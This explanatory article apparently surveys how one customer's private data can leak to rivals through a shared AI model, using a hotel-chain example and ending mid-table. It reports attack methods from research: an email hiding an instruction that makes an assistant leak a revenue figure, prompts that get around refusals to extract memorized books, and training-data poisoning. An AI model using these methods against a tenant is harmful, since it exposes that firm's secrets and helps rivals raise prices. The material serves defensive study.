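# Keeping one customer's private data from reaching its rivals through a shared AI model

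## How private data passes from one customer to another through a shared model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, a piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Building one is expensive, so most firms rent access to a model that a provider runs for many customers at once. Competitors can therefore end up sending their contracts, sales figures and plans to the same software, each trusting the provider to keep its data from the others. Each of these customers is a tenant, and a model that serves several tenants is a shared model. Cross-tenant leakage is any output or measurable behavior of the service that reveals one tenant's private information to another. Often the service leaks this information to a paying customer while working as designed, without any break-in.

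Suppose six hotel chains, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir, compete for the same guests in the same cities and all subscribe to one AI assistant. Their staff use it to draft letters and contracts, and it recommends a price for every room and night. Each chain gives it its occupancy (the share of rooms sold), the prices it plans to charge, and a contract with a large client, none of which the other five should see. Cedar has sold 71% of its rooms for the week of a trade fair. It plans to cut its rate from €190 to €165 if bookings stay flat, and it houses an airline's crews at €98 a night under a contract that ends in June. Birch could use the occupancy figure to guess that a price cut is coming, the planned rate to guess how deep the cut will be, and the contract to guess what to offer the airline and when.

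Regulators already worry about a similar risk. On 24 February 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar, which owns the hotel data analytics service STR. The CMA suspects the three chains of sharing competitively sensitive information through STR. STR is not a language model, and nobody has established a breach. The timetable in the CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) allowed until August 2026 for gathering information, and at that stage the CMA had not decided whether it had enough evidence to issue formal objections.

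### Where customer data enters

A model consists mostly of weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections in a network. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Fine-tuning adjusts them further using a smaller, specialized dataset. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters and a document store, and open the system to customers. When a customer asks something, the model computes an answer from its weights and its context window, which is all the text the software supplies for that request. Answering does not normally change the weights, but providers collect users' feedback and later use it for more fine-tuning.

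Customer data can enter a shared model during training or at runtime. In training, the data change the model's weights, which are used for everyone who uses the model. At runtime, software feeds the data to the model while it produces a particular answer. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains a settlement over rent-setting software, also distinguishes "runtime operation" from "model training".

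A provider has more control over data in stored documents than over data trained into a model's weights. Before each answer, software can check who owns a stored document and leave it out, but it cannot do the same with data in the weights. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, point out that a filter scanning a model's answers cannot determine whether a sentence derives from training documents that the reader has no right to see.

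### Five paths between tenants

The most familiar path is through training data. If the provider fine-tunes the assistant on all six chains' contracts, Alder may ask for a draft agreement on crew accommodation and receive one with Cedar's €98 in it. Bhatt and colleagues describe the same problem inside a single company, where a model fine-tuned on personnel files answers an employee outside the personnel department. How much customer data goes into training depends on the product. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) covers 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers and reports that all six train on users' chats. Anthropic, for example, announced in August 2025 that it would do so unless the user opted out. These terms apply to chat products, and a hotel chain buying under its own contract may well have negotiated different ones.

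A shared model can leak private documents it was never trained on if software retrieves them for it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software turns every stored document into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It converts the user's question in the same way, fetches the nearest few documents and pastes them in ahead of the question. If the six chains' files sit in one index and the software doesn't check who owns them, Elm's question about trade-fair prices will fetch Cedar's price plan because that is the closest match. Such matches are more likely between competitors because their documents cover the same subjects. *Security and Safety in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) adds that a tenant could deliberately word a question to land near another tenant's files.

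Many assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations and look them up later. If an assistant keeps all customers' notes in one store, Fir's manager may ask about airline contracts and get an answer that draws on what Cedar's manager typed last week. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic users in which a shared memory returned other users' entries in this way. Splitting the store, or checking who owned an entry before using it, prevented these leaks.

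A shared cache can leak private data through response times as well as by returning another customer's text. To save computation, serving software stores its intermediate results for text it has processed and reuses them when a later request opens with the same words, so the reply starts sooner. Dogwood can submit the opening of a letter it suspects Cedar of drafting, and a fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent those words. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) distinguished reused openings from new ones without error on all four models they tested, even over a real long-distance connection. They also found a simpler fault in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, that let one logged-in client restore another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials. They tested software that people run on their own machines, so their figures are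 weak evidence of how often large commercial services fail.

Finally, private data can leak through statistics. Suppose the assistant shows its users the average occupancy of Birch, Cedar and Fir, which is 70%. Birch knows its own figure, 64%. If Fir tells Birch its figure, 75%, Birch can calculate Cedar's: 3 × 70 − 64 − 75 = 71%. Summaries of how people use a chatbot can leak data in a similar way. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations, drops the small groups and publishes a short description of each remaining one. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on this system. An attacker with ordinary accounts submitted enough near-copies of a target's conversation to reach the minimum group size, so the target's was the only real conversation in the group. The copies also contained instructions to reveal the target's private details. On invented medical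 chats run through a local copy of Clio, the attack recovered the target's disease in up to 65% of cases, and its high-confidence answers were almost always right.

### Copies and estimates

In verbatim leakage, the model outputs the private text or record itself, as when €98 appears in Alder's draft. In inferential leakage, the output contains no private record but lets a rival estimate a private fact. Birch's subtraction is an example, since no line of Cedar's data ever left the system. A paraphrase falls somewhere between the two. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a fine-tuned model can disclose the substance of a policy without repeating any of its sentences, and a filter that looks for matching text would miss that.

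*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that estimates can be precise. It describes a guessing game in which a model's context window contains a secret and an instruction to protect it. The attacker sends k harmless prompts, reads the k replies, and guesses whether some statement b about the secret is true, for example that Cedar has sold more than 70% of its rooms. Beforehand, the attacker queries the same public model many times with invented secrets and uses the replies to estimate P(r | p, b), the probability of reply r to prompt p when b is true and when it is false. During the game, the attacker multiplies these probabilities over all k exchanges for each possible answer, then picks the answer that makes the observed replies more likely.

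Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random number to protect and a set of unrelated tasks. The models never revealed the number in 160 direct requests. But from their replies to the unrelated tasks, a trained decoder recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Opus. These are the best results across many prompts and decoders, and for two smaller models the decoder did no better than chance on numbers of four or more digits. The researchers suspect that the models avoid the protected digits in everything they write, so the missing digits reveal the number. Consistent with this, the decoder's accuracy per digit on Opus rose from 5%, no better than guessing, with a terse confidentiality instruction to 64% with a long one.

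The attack applies directly to the hotels, because an occupancy rate is a two-digit number. The attacker must know how many digits to expect, which is easy for a percentage, and the instruction must single out the protected figure. Birch must also be able to get replies from the assistant while Cedar's figure is in its context, either through pooled memory or by writing to an assistant that answers Cedar's mail. Facts in ordinary prose were harder to recover than digits. When the researchers looked for facts such as health conditions in a model's routine replies, their decoder found 14% of the true facts and a second model that simply read the text found 8%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%.

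### Accidents and probing

Much leakage happens without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) whose memory several users share. For example, one user might explain that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the agent would then apply that meaning to another user's question. Between 57% and 71% of later runs changed because of an earlier user's harmless remark. The researchers chose pairs of tasks that were likely to conflict, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use, and the changes produced wrong answers rather than revealing secrets. Still, if one customer's answers change because of what a rival typed, that customer could learn something from the change.

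Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested disclosure in 265 workplace scenarios where a team shares one system. They labeled every fact separately for whether the task calls for it and which people may see it. Agents passed on improper information more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it was plainly irrelevant. Memory helped them stick to facts that suited the task, but it also led them to share more facts with the wrong people. Cedar's planned price is highly relevant to a price recommendation for its rival Elm, so a system that selects facts by relevance will pick out that price when it should withhold it.

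Attackers can exploit the same mechanism deliberately. Bhatt and colleagues describe a sender who hides an instruction in an email. When the recipient asks an assistant to draft a reply, the assistant looks up a project's revenue, finds $7 million, and proposes a meeting on 7 May. The recipient notices nothing odd in the draft and sends it, revealing the figure to the sender.

### A rival as the attacker

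A competitor differs from the attacker privacy engineers often plan for, an outsider without an account who wants a named person's record. Birch has a paid account and every right to ask the assistant about hotel prices, so the provider cannot shut it out, and its probing looks like normal work. It knows the public room rates, the dates of the fairs and what an airline contract usually contains. The attacker in the Clio experiment needed only a patient's age, gender and one symptom to get started, and Birch begins with far more than that about Cedar. Birch also supplies its own data, which it can subtract from a shared figure or alter to see how the figure changes. It may also have a partner, as it did in Fir.

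A competitor does not need exact records either. The CMA defines information as competitively sensitive when it reduces uncertainty in the market and can influence other businesses' strategy, and a decent estimate does both. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Competition, antitrust and trade* lists price plans, market strategies, stock levels and spare capacity among the information rivals might exchange through a common provider. For spare capacity, knowing that Cedar is between 68% and 74% full is nearly as useful as knowing it is 71% full. Cedar might not even mind the leak, since, as the CMA notes, firms that can predict each other find it easier to coordinate. But guests would then pay more, so Cedar's consent would not be enough to justify the leak.

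Cedar's secret is its occupancy rate, which is calculated from thousands of bookings. If Cedar has 10,000 rooms, removing one guest's booking changes the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, so a provider could hide every individual guest perfectly and still expose the number Birch wants. Bhatt and colleagues raise this objection to safeguards that protect one record at a time, because sensitive business information tends to be spread over many related records.

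### What it means for a safeguard to hold

Providers and regulators rely on four main safeguards. An aggregation threshold allows the release of a statistic only if enough contributors supplied data for it. It is often combined with a dominance cap, which limits the share any one contributor may supply. A data age rule prevents data from being used or shared until a set time has passed. Differential privacy adds random noise so that one unit of data, which may be a single record or everything from one tenant, can change the probability of any output only by a limited factor. Tenant isolation keeps each customer's data, weights, memory and caches out of any computation done for another customer.

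A reasonable test for all four is whether a rival can work out more than it could have without the other customer's data. Suppose Birch can use public prices and its own bookings to estimate Cedar's occupancy to within ten percentage points. If a month of using the assistant narrows that to three, the safeguard has failed, even if Birch never saw any of Cedar's documents. The safeguard holds if Birch's best guess is no better than it would have been had Cedar never supplied its data, or better only by a margin fixed in advance and too small to act on. A simpler standard is available for verbatim leakage. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) treats sharing as safe only if private content never reaches a place that other users can read, and checks this by planting invented private facts and looking for them in other users' memory stores.

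An opponent with an account can try repeatedly, so it matters whether a safeguard means that data never leaks or only that it rarely does. Bhatt and colleagues separate deterministic safeguards, which rule a disclosure out, from probabilistic ones, which make it less likely. If a filter stops 99% of leaking answers and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. An assistant that used nobody's data would pass all of these tests but be of little use for pricing rooms, so the verdict must also count what the six chains give up for their protection.

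## What attacks have recovered from trained models

A model memorizes a training example when it stores the example in its weights and someone can later reproduce it. Birch's ability to get Cedar's €98 crew rate out of a model trained on all six chains' contracts depends on whether the model memorized that rate.

Training can make a model store parts of its examples, even though nobody instructs it to. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the algorithm computes a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to that token beforehand, and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. General knowledge of contracts is enough to predict most of Cedar's contract, because most of it resembles other contracts, but no general rule predicts the number 98 in its price. The penalty for that token is 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 1%, and 0.1 at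 90%. The weights can reduce the penalty that far only by encoding the price in some form.

A large network can store many such details, but not all of its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that nobody fully understands why training stores some passages and not others.

### How an extraction attack works

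An extraction attack queries a model to make it reproduce memorized training data. The attacker collects a large amount of output by prompting the model with either generic phrases or a prefix (the opening words of a document that may have been in the training data). Most of the output is newly composed, so the attacker ranks highest the passages to which the target model gives a high probability and a similar model trained on different data gives a low one. The attacker then checks the top passages against the original data, or against other sources if the original is unavailable.

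In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, a model trained on public web pages. Each passage appeared in only one training document, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. Because the researchers had to confirm passages by searching the web by hand, the confirmed passages made up only about 0.00001% of the training data, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023).

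Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorization by what the attacker knows. A training example x is extractably memorized if an attacker who has never seen the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output x. It is discoverably memorized if the model outputs x when given its prefix, the exact text that preceded x in training. Outsiders rarely have the prefix, so researchers usually treat the discoverable share as an upper limit on what a real attacker could get. A rival may have much of it, however, because contracts follow templates. If the airline sent Birch and Cedar the same draft, Birch already has most of Cedar's prefix.

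Before 2023, researchers had shown that models could complete roughly 1% of their training text from a prefix of about 50 tokens, but actual attacks had confirmed almost no copied text. To find out why, Nasr and colleagues attacked nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output, and used software to find stretches of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was copied, amounting to 365,000 to 2.9 million distinct passages per model. The earlier attacks had mostly worked, but the attackers had no way to confirm it.

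*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that models reproduced more training text when they were bigger, when the text occurred more often in training, and when the attacker supplied a longer prefix. Cooper and colleagues tried prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens on several books and found that the recoverable share of each book leveled off as the prefixes got longer. They could not extract long stretches of one book at any length they tried, even though the model had trained on it.

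### Repeated attempts

Tests for discoverable memorization usually give a yes or no after one attempt, with the model set to pick the most probable token at every step. Commercial services normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers and an attacker can keep trying. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore work with the probability q that a single attempt reproduces the passage. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a passage of 50 tokens at 90% each has q = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. An attacker who wants that chance to be at least p needs

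n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

attempts. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the single deterministic attempt took a wrong turn at one token and missed the passage, yet q was 16.2%. Fourteen random attempts would have a better than 90% chance of recovering it. If q is 0.1%, the same chance takes 2,302 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues applied this measure to 10,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The emails are in the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. When given the first 50 tokens of an email, the version with 2.8 billion weights reproduced the next 50 for 1.3% of the emails in one deterministic attempt, and for up to 9.04% with enough random attempts. For the version with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Lucky guessing explains little of this. For 4.4% of the Enron passages, the smaller model had a 90% chance of reproducing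 the text within 500,000 attempts, compared with only 0.3% of passages from emails outside its training data.

The same arithmetic suggests limiting queries as a defense, since an attacker who gets only a handful of attempts will usually do worse than the deterministic test predicts. But providers' limits are loose. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) notes that in September 2024 a $5 plan allowed 500 queries a minute to GPT-4. At that rate, 2,302 attempts take less than five minutes.

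An attacker can also recover more training data by varying the prompt and the model. More and colleagues tested 100,000 passages from Pythia's training data and counted a passage as extracted if any variant of the attack recovered it. Minor changes to the prompt, such as shortening it or adding random characters in front, raised the total by over 20%. Attacking several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) raised it by up to 1.5 times, and combining the methods at least doubled it. Shorter prompts and smaller models did worse on average but recovered some passages that the stronger setups missed.

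More and colleagues also tried to extract 2,000 personal details, such as contact information, that appear in the training data. The best single setup recovered 22% of them, and a combination of checkpoints recovered 33%. The provider of a shared service updates its model regularly and often sells it in several sizes. If each version has trained on Cedar's contract, Birch can try to extract it from each one.

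These totals are realistic only for an attacker who can recognize the right answer. More and colleagues had the training data, so they could count one correct completion among many wrong ones. Birch would see €98 from one version, €104 from another and €91 from a third. It could look for a figure that comes up unusually often, but that might just be the market rate.

### Books from open and production models

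Developers further train chat models to act as helpful assistants and decline some requests, which hides much of what the models have memorized. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, at first looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model Nasr and colleagues had tested. They then found a kind of prompt that made it drop its chat style and produce ordinary web text. These prompts made it emit training data 150 times as often, and $200 of queries recovered more than 10,000 examples. The method did not work on the other production models they tried.

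Later work tested whole documents rather than scattered passages, which is closer to what a customer worries about. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They slid a window through each book ten characters at a time and computed the probability that the model, given 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was above 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training, and nothing in those books came near the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

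Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, on average, about 0.6% of the sequences they sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The rate varied widely between books. The model had memorized nearly all of *1984*, and the researchers could generate a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. Passages that the model would complete at least half the time covered 43% of the Harry Potter book but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. A provider could therefore truthfully say that its model memorizes well under 1% of its customers' documents even if the model can reproduce one customer's entire contract.

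*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four commercial services in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a book with an instruction to continue it, then repeatedly asked for more. Two models complied. The other two refused at first, so the researchers submitted many slightly garbled versions of the instruction until one worked. They counted a passage as extracted only if it was nearly exact and at least 100 words long. The table shows the best run for the first Harry Potter book.

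| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation queries | Refusal to get around at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table can't be used to rank the services by safety. The test also favored extraction, because the team mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorized. Even so, most of their runs on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. All four models have since had successors. Still, the results show that the safeguards around a commercial service do not reliably prevent models from revealing memorized text.

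### Fine-tuning on several customers' data

Recovering widely quoted books from models pre-trained on the public web is a poor guide to whether an attack could recover Cedar's contract from a model fine-tuned on customers' files. Fine-tuning datasets often hold only a few thousand records, and training usually goes over them several times.

*CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) considers a case much like the hotels'. Several organizations pool their reports of cyberattacks to fine-tune a shared model, and one member tries to learn another's internal addresses or unpatched software. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, one on 5,093 records and the other on 12,945. To imitate an attacker who had seen only a cleaned copy of the data, they deleted the sensitive items, built prefixes from the remaining text, and collected the models' continuations.

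The attack recovered between 12% and 22% of the sensitive details, depending on the type of item. Some of this is weak evidence of memorization, because the highest rates were mostly for port numbers and software versions, and a common port such as 80 is easy to guess. Email addresses are harder to guess, and the attack recovered about 13% of them from each model. The researchers trained on the data 14 times, which gives a model far more chances to memorize rare details than the two or three passes that many fine-tuning jobs use.

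Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned four models more gently, with three passes over about 5,000 math and coding problems. They then asked each model for problems on some 400 topics, about 40,000 outputs in all, and checked how many training problems came back almost word for word. Without any tampering, the models reproduced between 1.2% and 2.4% of the training problems. The same models produced at most 0.5% before fine-tuning, so most of the leakage came from the new data. The attacker needed to know only the general subject of the training data, which a rival would know, and did not need a prefix or access to the models' probabilities.

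Both groups counted leaks across the whole training set. Birch wants Cedar's records in particular, and neither result shows that an attacker can recover a chosen contributor's records. Naming Cedar in the prompt might help, since Cedar's contracts contain its name, but the model might just invent a plausible Cedar contract.

A provider can fine-tune all of a model's weights, or freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that work alongside the originals. Using an adapter probably isn't enough to protect Cedar, though it is reasonable to expect an adapter to memorize less than full fine-tuning on the same data, because smaller models memorize less than larger ones. An adapter for a model with 7 billion weights can easily have 20 million of its own, and a price with enough context to find it again takes up perhaps a few hundred bits, so the adapter has room for a few thousand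 contract prices. And if all six chains use one adapter trained on everyone's contracts, each chain can query it for the others' prices, whatever the adapter's size.

### A contributor who tampers with the data

A rival that supplies training data can query the finished model and can also poison the data, which means planting examples in it to change how the model behaves. Furukawa and Oprea studied an attacker who contributes a small number of harmless-looking examples, knows the subject of the fine-tuning but not which model the provider uses, and later sees only the model's ordinary answers.

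The attacker adds some normal problems with solutions to the training data. For each one, the attacker also adds an exchange in which someone asks for a problem on that topic and receives the same problem. The model learns from these exchanges to answer such requests with problems from its training set. It then also gives out problems that other people contributed, even though the poisoned examples don't mention those people or their data.

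Planting fifty examples, about 1% of the dataset, raised the share of other contributors' problems that the model reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84% in the case with the largest increase. In another case, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The effect varied widely, and with 100 planted examples the share for one model on one dataset rose only from 1.19% to 1.28%. Sending more queries also recovered more problems, eventually 19% of them from one model.

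Attackers who could only chat with a hosted model, and so could not write both halves of an exchange, usually did less well. In the setting where 100 directly submitted examples produced a rate of 8.44%, chatting produced 3.49%. Birch would probably be limited to chatting if the provider trains on its customers' conversations. If the provider accepts uploaded documents or example replies, Birch is closer to the attacker who submits examples directly.

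Screening the contributions did not help much. Furukawa and Oprea tried three programs that look for unusual text and one language model that judged the quality of each example. The best detector caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. The poisoned examples are ordinary problems on the right subject, so these results are unsurprising. Training the model only on the replies, not on the users' requests, reduced leakage of the requests, though poisoning still increased it in most cases. A provider can easily make that change, but it does less for a chain whose secrets are in the replies, such as a contract that the assistant drafted.

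### Removing duplicates and personal details

Repetition makes text easier to extract, so many developers delete duplicate passages before training. Tests of this defense have given mixed results. More and colleagues extracted less from Pythia models trained on a deduplicated dataset, though combining prompts and checkpoints still recovered much more than a single attack. In the free-running attack by Nasr and colleagues, the deduplicated models leaked no less memorized text than the originals. It made up 0.60% of the output of the deduplicated model with 6.9 billion weights, against 0.55% for the ordinary one. More's team measured completions of a known prefix, while Nasr's team measured whatever the model wrote, so both results can be right. Deduplication seems to lower the odds of extracting a given passage without stopping a patient attacker from finding others.

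Deduplication removes identical passages, but business secrets often repeat as facts in different wording. Cedar's rate of €98 may appear in the contract, in monthly invoices and in a dozen emails, all worded differently, and deduplication would leave every one of them in place. Batan Arachchige and colleagues found a similar problem in their threat reports, where the same ports and software versions recur across many records and the model needed them for its task.

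Scrubbing deletes or masks sensitive items before training, usually with software that recognizes names, addresses and similar patterns. It can be very effective for the items it catches, since a model cannot memorize a phone number that was never in its training data. But Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that such tools struggle with disguised items and unusual formats. A more basic problem for the hotels is that the secret is often the useful part of the record. Masking the names in Cedar's contract leaves a rate for airline crews at trade-fair hotels until June, which anyone in the business could trace to Cedar. Masking the rate and dates too would protect Cedar, but the model would then learn little about pricing from the contract. Bhatt and colleagues add that neither deduplication nor scrubbing comes with a formal guarantee.

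### Refusals and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for memorized text. It costs little and stops casual attempts. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, it stopped GPT-4.1 at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter. But the researchers recovered more of the books they tested when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. The same request could fail at one moment and succeed later. The text was still in the weights, so refusals only increased the number of attempts needed to extract it, and a determined rival can make those attempts.

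Refusals may also work less well for Cedar's problem than for preventing the copying of novels. A request to recite a famous book is easy to recognize, but Birch's request for a draft crew contract is the kind of work the assistant is meant to do. A model that refused such requests would be useless to all six chains.

If Cedar leaves the service and demands that the provider remove its data, retraining the model without that data would work but would be very expensive. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model's weights to try to remove particular content. According to Batan Arachchige and colleagues, these methods are still expensive, require access to the weights, and can damage knowledge the provider wanted to keep. It is also hard to confirm that they have worked, because the model may still reveal the data when a question is asked differently.

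Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, show how easily such a check could miss something. They collected 16,700 English web passages that lead up to a Twitter handle, an email address or a phone number. They had the passages translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and tested whether seven models would complete them correctly. A search for a sample of the translations found no copies online, so the models had probably seen only the English versions.

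Llama 3.2 3B gave the right handle 548 times in English and 501 times in Italian. Across the four multilingual models, the best result in another language was 69% of the English count for email addresses and 29% for phone numbers. Models trained mainly on English transferred much less. Some of the correct handles may have been guesses, since people often base their handles on their names, and names stay the same in translation. This could help explain why phone numbers, which nobody can guess from a name, transferred worst.

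Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fact deleted in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese. They did not test unlearning themselves, but their results make that finding more plausible. A provider that removes Cedar's contract and then checks only in English therefore has little evidence that the contract is gone. It also has little evidence that a refusal rule or output filter works in other languages if the rule or filter was written and tested in only one.

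Their results with paraphrased passages are more encouraging for Cedar. When they paraphrased the English passages in English, the models gave only a quarter to a third as many correct handles and email addresses. Paraphrasing in another language cut the count to about a tenth. So an attacker who knows the exact wording has a large advantage over one who knows only the subject. Cedar would benefit from writing its contracts in its own words, but loses some of that benefit whenever it signs the airline's standard form.

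### From public text to a private contract

Most of these experiments used public text because researchers need to know what was in the training data. Cedar's contract differs from public text in some ways that raise the risk of its being recovered and in others that lower it.

Famous books probably overstate it. Their text recurs in quotations, reviews and pirated copies, so a model may meet the same sentence hundreds of times in pre-training. *Sandman Slim* is a better comparison for a document with few copies, and the models memorized very little of it. If a provider put Cedar's contract into a pre-training dataset of trillions of tokens and the model met it once, the chance of getting the price back out would probably be small. Later training may also wear away some of what the model stored. A small chance isn't zero, though, since every passage recovered from GPT-2 came from a single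 document. (A document can repeat a passage many times, and training can go over a document more than once, so those passages were not necessarily seen only once.)

Fine-tuning is the greater danger. In a setup like Furukawa and Oprea's, the model trains three times on a contract that appears once in the dataset, and the dataset has about 5,000 records instead of billions. If 800 of those records belonged to Cedar and leaked at the rates Furukawa and Oprea found without poisoning, 10 to 19 of them would come out almost word for word. With 50 poisoned examples, around 70 would in the worst case. This is only a rough guide, because business documents could leak at quite different rates from math problems.

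Even then, Birch would have to pick those records out of roughly 40,000 unlabeled outputs, most of them invented. A nearly exact copy may also get the one important detail wrong. Furukawa and Oprea accepted small changes of wording, and under a measure like that, a copy of Cedar's contract would count as a success even if it said €89 instead of €98. An error that small wouldn't stop a copy of a novel from infringing copyright, but it would give Birch a bad estimate of Cedar's price.

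Extraction tests miss inferential leakage. A model trained on Cedar's contracts might steer Elm toward rates just below €98, and that would not have counted as a leak in any of these experiments. A failed attack also doesn't prove that the weights contain no private data, as the extra chapters from GPT-4.1 showed. A provider can learn more by planting invented contracts in its own training data and trying to recover them, because it then knows exactly what to look for and how often it appeared in training.

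## Requiring a minimum number of contributors

Providers often share sensitive figures only after combining data from a minimum number of contributors, called an aggregation threshold. With a threshold of five, the hotels' assistant could show the average crew rate for all six chains but not the average for Birch, Cedar and Fir alone. Providers sometimes also limit each contributor's share of the data, which is called a dominance cap, because if Cedar had 95% of the rooms, an average over all six chains weighted by rooms would be nearly identical to Cedar's own figure.

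Both rules resemble k-anonymity, an older standard for publishing tables of personal records. A table is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider might already know, such as age and postcode. Someone who looks up a neighbor then finds at least k matching records and can't tell which is the neighbor's.

But k-anonymity counts records, and five records may all come from one firm. A threshold for business data has to count firms, and should count sister companies as one. K-anonymity also fails when all the records in a group have the same sensitive value. If all five hotels in a group charge €190, Birch learns Cedar's price without working out which record is Cedar's.

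### The numbers regulators have chosen

The best-known thresholds come from a "safety zone" that the US antitrust agencies set out in the 1990s for surveys of prices and wages in health care. Firms in other industries also came to rely on it. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if an independent party ran it, each statistic used data from at least five contributors, none accounted for more than 25% of the statistic, and the data were over three months old. The Department of Justice withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it outdated and too permissive about information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew it that July.

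The withdrawal left firms without a minimum number of contributors to aim for. In a May 2026 court filing, the US Department of Justice said the risk from detailed data falls on a spectrum and depends on the case, and warned that even averages and anonymized figures can harm competition.

That filing explains a proposed settlement with Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected data from nearly all the large US chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports comparing their prices, costs and output. The Federal Register (2026) prints the terms, which include three minimums:

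- In reports that cover at least half of US sales in their segment, every total or average needs data from at least three processors, and no processor may supply more than 70% of the data in the report.
- In the same reports, the average for a quartile (a quarter of the ranked contributors) needs at least three complexes, or production sites.
- An Agri Stats subsidiary that sells price reports to any buyer may add a product category only if at least five processors make the product and none has more than 50% of the sales. The US government can also approve exceptions.

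These limits are looser than the old safety zone, and the wording leaves gaps. The 70% cap seems to apply to the report as a whole, so a single figure in it could be more lopsided. The quartile rule counts sites, so three sites owned by one company might satisfy it, although a general ban on reporting any single contributor's data may prevent that. In reports that cover less than half of the market, an average needs more than one contributor, but the limits don't specify how many.

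The settlement relies more on bans than on minimum numbers of contributors. Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports and wait before publishing other data. It may no longer publish most site-level figures, rankings, lists of participants or even the number of contributors behind a figure. The Department insisted on ending the sales reports, which held the most sensitive data, instead of modifying them or relying on a minimum, because processors had used them for decades to raise prices.

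The judgment was still a proposal when the Federal Register printed it. A federal court in Minnesota can enter it only after a public comment period, and only if the court finds that it serves the public interest. In the meantime, an order the court entered on 18 May 2026 requires Agri Stats to follow the proposed terms.

### Working backward from an average

Birch needed Fir's help to work out Cedar's occupancy exactly, but a contributor can learn a lot by removing only its own data from an average. Suppose three firms have 70%, 20% and 10% of a market and charge 100, 90 and 80. The weighted average is

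0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 96,

and it satisfies a rule of three contributors with none above 70%. The firm with 20% knows its own price, so it can calculate (96 − 0.2 × 90) / 0.8 = 97.5. This is the average of its two rivals' prices, and it is already close to the leader's 100. If the firm also knows that the smallest rival charges somewhere between 70 and 90, it can narrow the leader's price to between 98.6 and 101.4.

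The attacker's uncertainty about the target's price equals its uncertainty about everyone else's average price, multiplied by the others' combined share and divided by the target's share. The table applies this to three sets of limits, assuming the attacker knows everyone's share and can guess the others' average price to within 10.

| Rule | A market the rule allows: attacker, target, everyone else | Attacker's error about the target's price |
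|---|---|---|
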